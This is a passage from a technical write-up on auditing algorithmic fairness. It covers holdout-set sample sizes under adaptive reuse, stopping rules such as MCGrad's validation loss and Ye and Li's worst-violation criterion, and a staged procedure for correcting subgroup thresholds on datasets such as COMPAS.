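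For up to U proposals, this holds with probability 1 − δ if the number of records in the holdout set is at least

n = 65 ln(2U/δ) / ε³

With 1,000 proposals, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the formula requires about 5.5 million records. If the participants had fixed all 1,000 proposals in advance, the same reasoning would require only about 136,000. The requirement is about 40 times larger because participants can react to each answer, so the proof has to cover every sequence of acceptances and rejections they might see.

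The required size of the holdout set depends only slightly on the number of proposals and far more on the tolerance ε. A million proposals would require 9.1 million records, whereas halving ε multiplies the requirement by eight. At an ε of 1%, the holdout set would need 689 million records, about twice the population of the United States.

These figures describe the worst case, and the formula is somewhat loose. An exact count of the possible sequences of answers reduces the 5.5 million to about 2.3 million. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention that adding random noise to the checks could improve the formula by a factor of √(1/ε), or about 4.5 in this example.

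Some of this need for data is unavoidable, at least for multicalibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of records needed grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the tolerance, when the number of groups increases as ε shrinks. For calibration across the population as a whole, it grows only as about 1/ε². A threshold loop may need less data than multicalibration because it checks one or two error rates per group instead of every score level.

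In practice, people use far smaller holdout sets and accept the risk. In Globus-Harris and colleagues' experiment on employment in New York, the holdout set had about 39,400 people. With that many people, the formula would support an ε no smaller than about 0.22, even for only 11 proposals. To save time, they left out the safeguards for reusing the holdout set in their class trial. Ye and Li say that when data are limited, people commonly use the same data to fit corrections and to check them.

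### A cap on updates

A cap on the number of corrections guarantees that the loop ends, but not that the remaining disparities are small. In the earlier cycle between groups A and B, an odd number of corrections leaves A's FPR 10 points below its complement's, and an even number leaves B's FPR 10 points above its complement's. An auditor who chose a cap of 20 instead of 21 would unknowingly decide which group is left with the disparity.

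A cap on the number of updates is more informative when it is derived from a potential function. If a bias bounty program accepts more updates than the potential allows, some of the accepted improvements must not have been real.

Capping the rounds can also make it safer to reuse data. For the setting where only positive cases are labelled, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) gives a guarantee for a loop that uses the same calibration data in every round. The auditor must choose a finite list of possible corrections before seeing the data. Each step has a fixed size, and the number of updates is at most 4D/ε², rounded up, where D is the average squared distance between the starting scores and the best possible ones. If D is 0.04 and ε is 0.1, the limit is 16. The loop can therefore reach only a finite set of predictors, known in advance, so the proof can bound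 the measurement error for all of them at once.

Similar reasoning applies to thresholds on COMPAS. With 11,907 subgroups and 11 possible cutoffs, each round has about 131,000 possible corrections, and three rounds can lead to at most about 2 quadrillion sets of thresholds. The margin of error grows much more slowly than this number because it depends on the number's logarithm. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so allowing four times as many rounds about doubles the margin.

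### Validation loss and MCGrad

MCGrad, the program that Meta uses to adjust scores, uses its overall performance on validation data to determine when to stop. The user names attributes such as age and country, and the program trains decision trees to find regions where the current scores are too high or too low. It then corrects the scores and repeats. Repetition is needed because a correction in one region can harm another, and because the corrected scores may include new values that are themselves miscalibrated. When Tax and colleagues allowed only one round, the multicalibration error more than doubled on 6 of 11 public datasets.

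After each round, MCGrad measures log loss on the validation data, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most. It stops when the loss rises and records how many rounds came before the rise. If the first round already raises the loss, it returns the original scores. Otherwise it trains again for that number of rounds on all the data, including the validation data. Testing the final scores therefore requires a separate set of data.

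Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad in production with live A/B tests on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, a standard method that recalibrates all scores with a single curve. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them. On another platform, it improved log loss for 88.7% of more than 120 models, and for 80.3% of 65 models in a later period.

Some models got worse. For the worst-affected tenth in the later period, log loss rose by at least 1.75% and a common measure of calibration error by at least 26%. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of these cases and mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test sets from clearly different populations. Stopping on validation loss offers little protection if the people in the validation data don't resemble those the model will later score.

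These production figures are all averages over everyone a model scores, and an average can improve while a small group gets worse. Suppose a round lowers log loss by 0.005 for 9,800 people and raises it by 0.1 for the other 200. The average falls by 0.0029, so the loop accepts the round and continues. The results are therefore strong evidence that repeated corrections with early stopping can improve a model overall, but weak evidence about how those corrections affect the smallest groups.

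MCGrad also adjusts scores, not thresholds, and its stopping rule is poorly suited to a loop that adjusts thresholds. A rule that stops when overall error rises would have ruled out the hand-picked pair of thresholds on COMPAS, which nearly closed both error-rate gaps but slightly increased the total number of errors.

### Stopping on the worst violation

Ye and Li analyse a stopping rule for MCBoost that is based on the worst remaining violation instead of the average loss. In each round, an auditing program fits possible corrections on one set of data, measures them on another, and selects the one with the largest violation. The loop stops if that violation, adjusted for the size of the correction, is no larger than a tolerance α. For a correction that moves a whole group by the same amount, the adjusted violation is the group's gap multiplied by the square root of its share of the population.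 The rule therefore allows larger gaps in smaller groups, as in the square-root column of the table.

Ye and Li prove that stopping in this way certifies multicalibration, but only to within 2/κ times the tolerance. The 2 allows for measurement error, and the 1/κ allows for an auditor that may miss the worst violation but always finds one at least κ times as strong. For a group with 10% of the population and a tolerance of 5 points, the limit is 10 points with a perfect auditor (κ = 1) and 20 points if κ is one half.

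Determining κ requires an independent way to find the worst violation. An exhaustive search would find it on COMPAS, but German Credit has too many possible subgroups.

The proof also requires the slope of the loss to change smoothly. Thresholds aimed at a fixed FPR minimise pinball loss, which Ye and Li count among the losses that qualify. But the slope of pinball loss jumps at each person's score, so the condition can hold only on average, and only if the scores do not cluster as the COMPAS ratings do.

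#### Calibration against overall risk

In simulations, Ye and Li found a trade-off between calibration and overall accuracy. They generated outcomes from five continuous attributes and two binary ones representing gender and ethnicity. They then varied the number of groups and score bands that the loop could correct. More groups and narrower bands improved calibration but could slightly increase overall squared error, especially when this split the data into many small cells. Even at its best stopping point, MCBoost had a somewhat higher error than ordinary boosting, which optimizes only accuracy.

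The type of correction also affected overall error. When the four demographic groups were not treated separately, shifting everyone in a score band by the same amount began to increase error after only a few rounds. Corrections that used the other attributes, or treated the groups separately, generally kept error stable or reduced it.

Ye and Li compared several ways to choose the stopping point. Three-fold cross-validation, which rotates the data between fitting and checking, worked well throughout. Stopping after several rounds without improvement did slightly worse because it required setting aside extra data for monitoring. With more data, the best stopping point came later, and the choice of round mattered less.

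This was one simulated design, so the size of the trade-off may differ elsewhere. The result does not really conflict with Meta's. MCGrad stops as soon as overall loss rises, so it never makes the model less accurate to improve calibration, and it leaves any remaining miscalibration uncorrected. For a loop meant to reduce disparities between groups, the worst violation is the better quantity to watch, but the auditor should also limit how much overall error may rise.

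### A procedure for threshold corrections

No single rule is enough, but an auditor can combine several so that each makes up for a weakness in another. The most useful change is to keep the holdout set out of the correction loop. If its results never influence a correction, the auditor uses it only to compare a short list of finished candidates, and the huge data requirements for adaptive reuse do not apply.

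1. **Write down the choices before the first scan.** These are the groups and their minimum size, the comparison or fixed target, the direction of correction, the tolerance, the largest acceptable rise in any group's FPR or false negative rate and in overall error, and the maximum number of rounds.
2. **Divide the people at random into three sets.** Use one for the loop, one as the holdout set and one for a final test.
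3. **Run the loop on its own set only.** Save the complete set of thresholds after every round. Stop at the tolerance, at the maximum number of rounds, or when a set of thresholds repeats an earlier one.
4. **Compare all the saved rounds on the holdout set.** Include the original thresholds as round zero. Reject any round that breaks the limits from step 1, and keep the one with the smallest worst gap, even if later rounds exist.
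5. **Test the chosen thresholds once on the final set.** The winner of a comparison usually looks slightly better than it is, so only this result is fit to publish.
6. **If the test fails, keep the original thresholds.** Adjusting the corrections and testing them again on the same people would turn the final set into another holdout set. A second attempt needs new data.

A maximum of about ten rounds seems reasonable for a first attempt. On COMPAS and German Credit, the top score fell mostly in the early rounds, and the auditor can discard any rounds that did not help.

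The final set must be large enough to reveal a failure. For an FPR of about 25%, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 290 true negatives in the group. An auditor who wants the intervals for ten groups to all be right 95% of the time needs about 590 in each. COMPAS has 3,963 true negatives, so a quarter of the file would contain about 990, about 450 of them Black defendants. That is enough to check one broad correction by race, but far too few to confirm a separate threshold for young women with felony charges.
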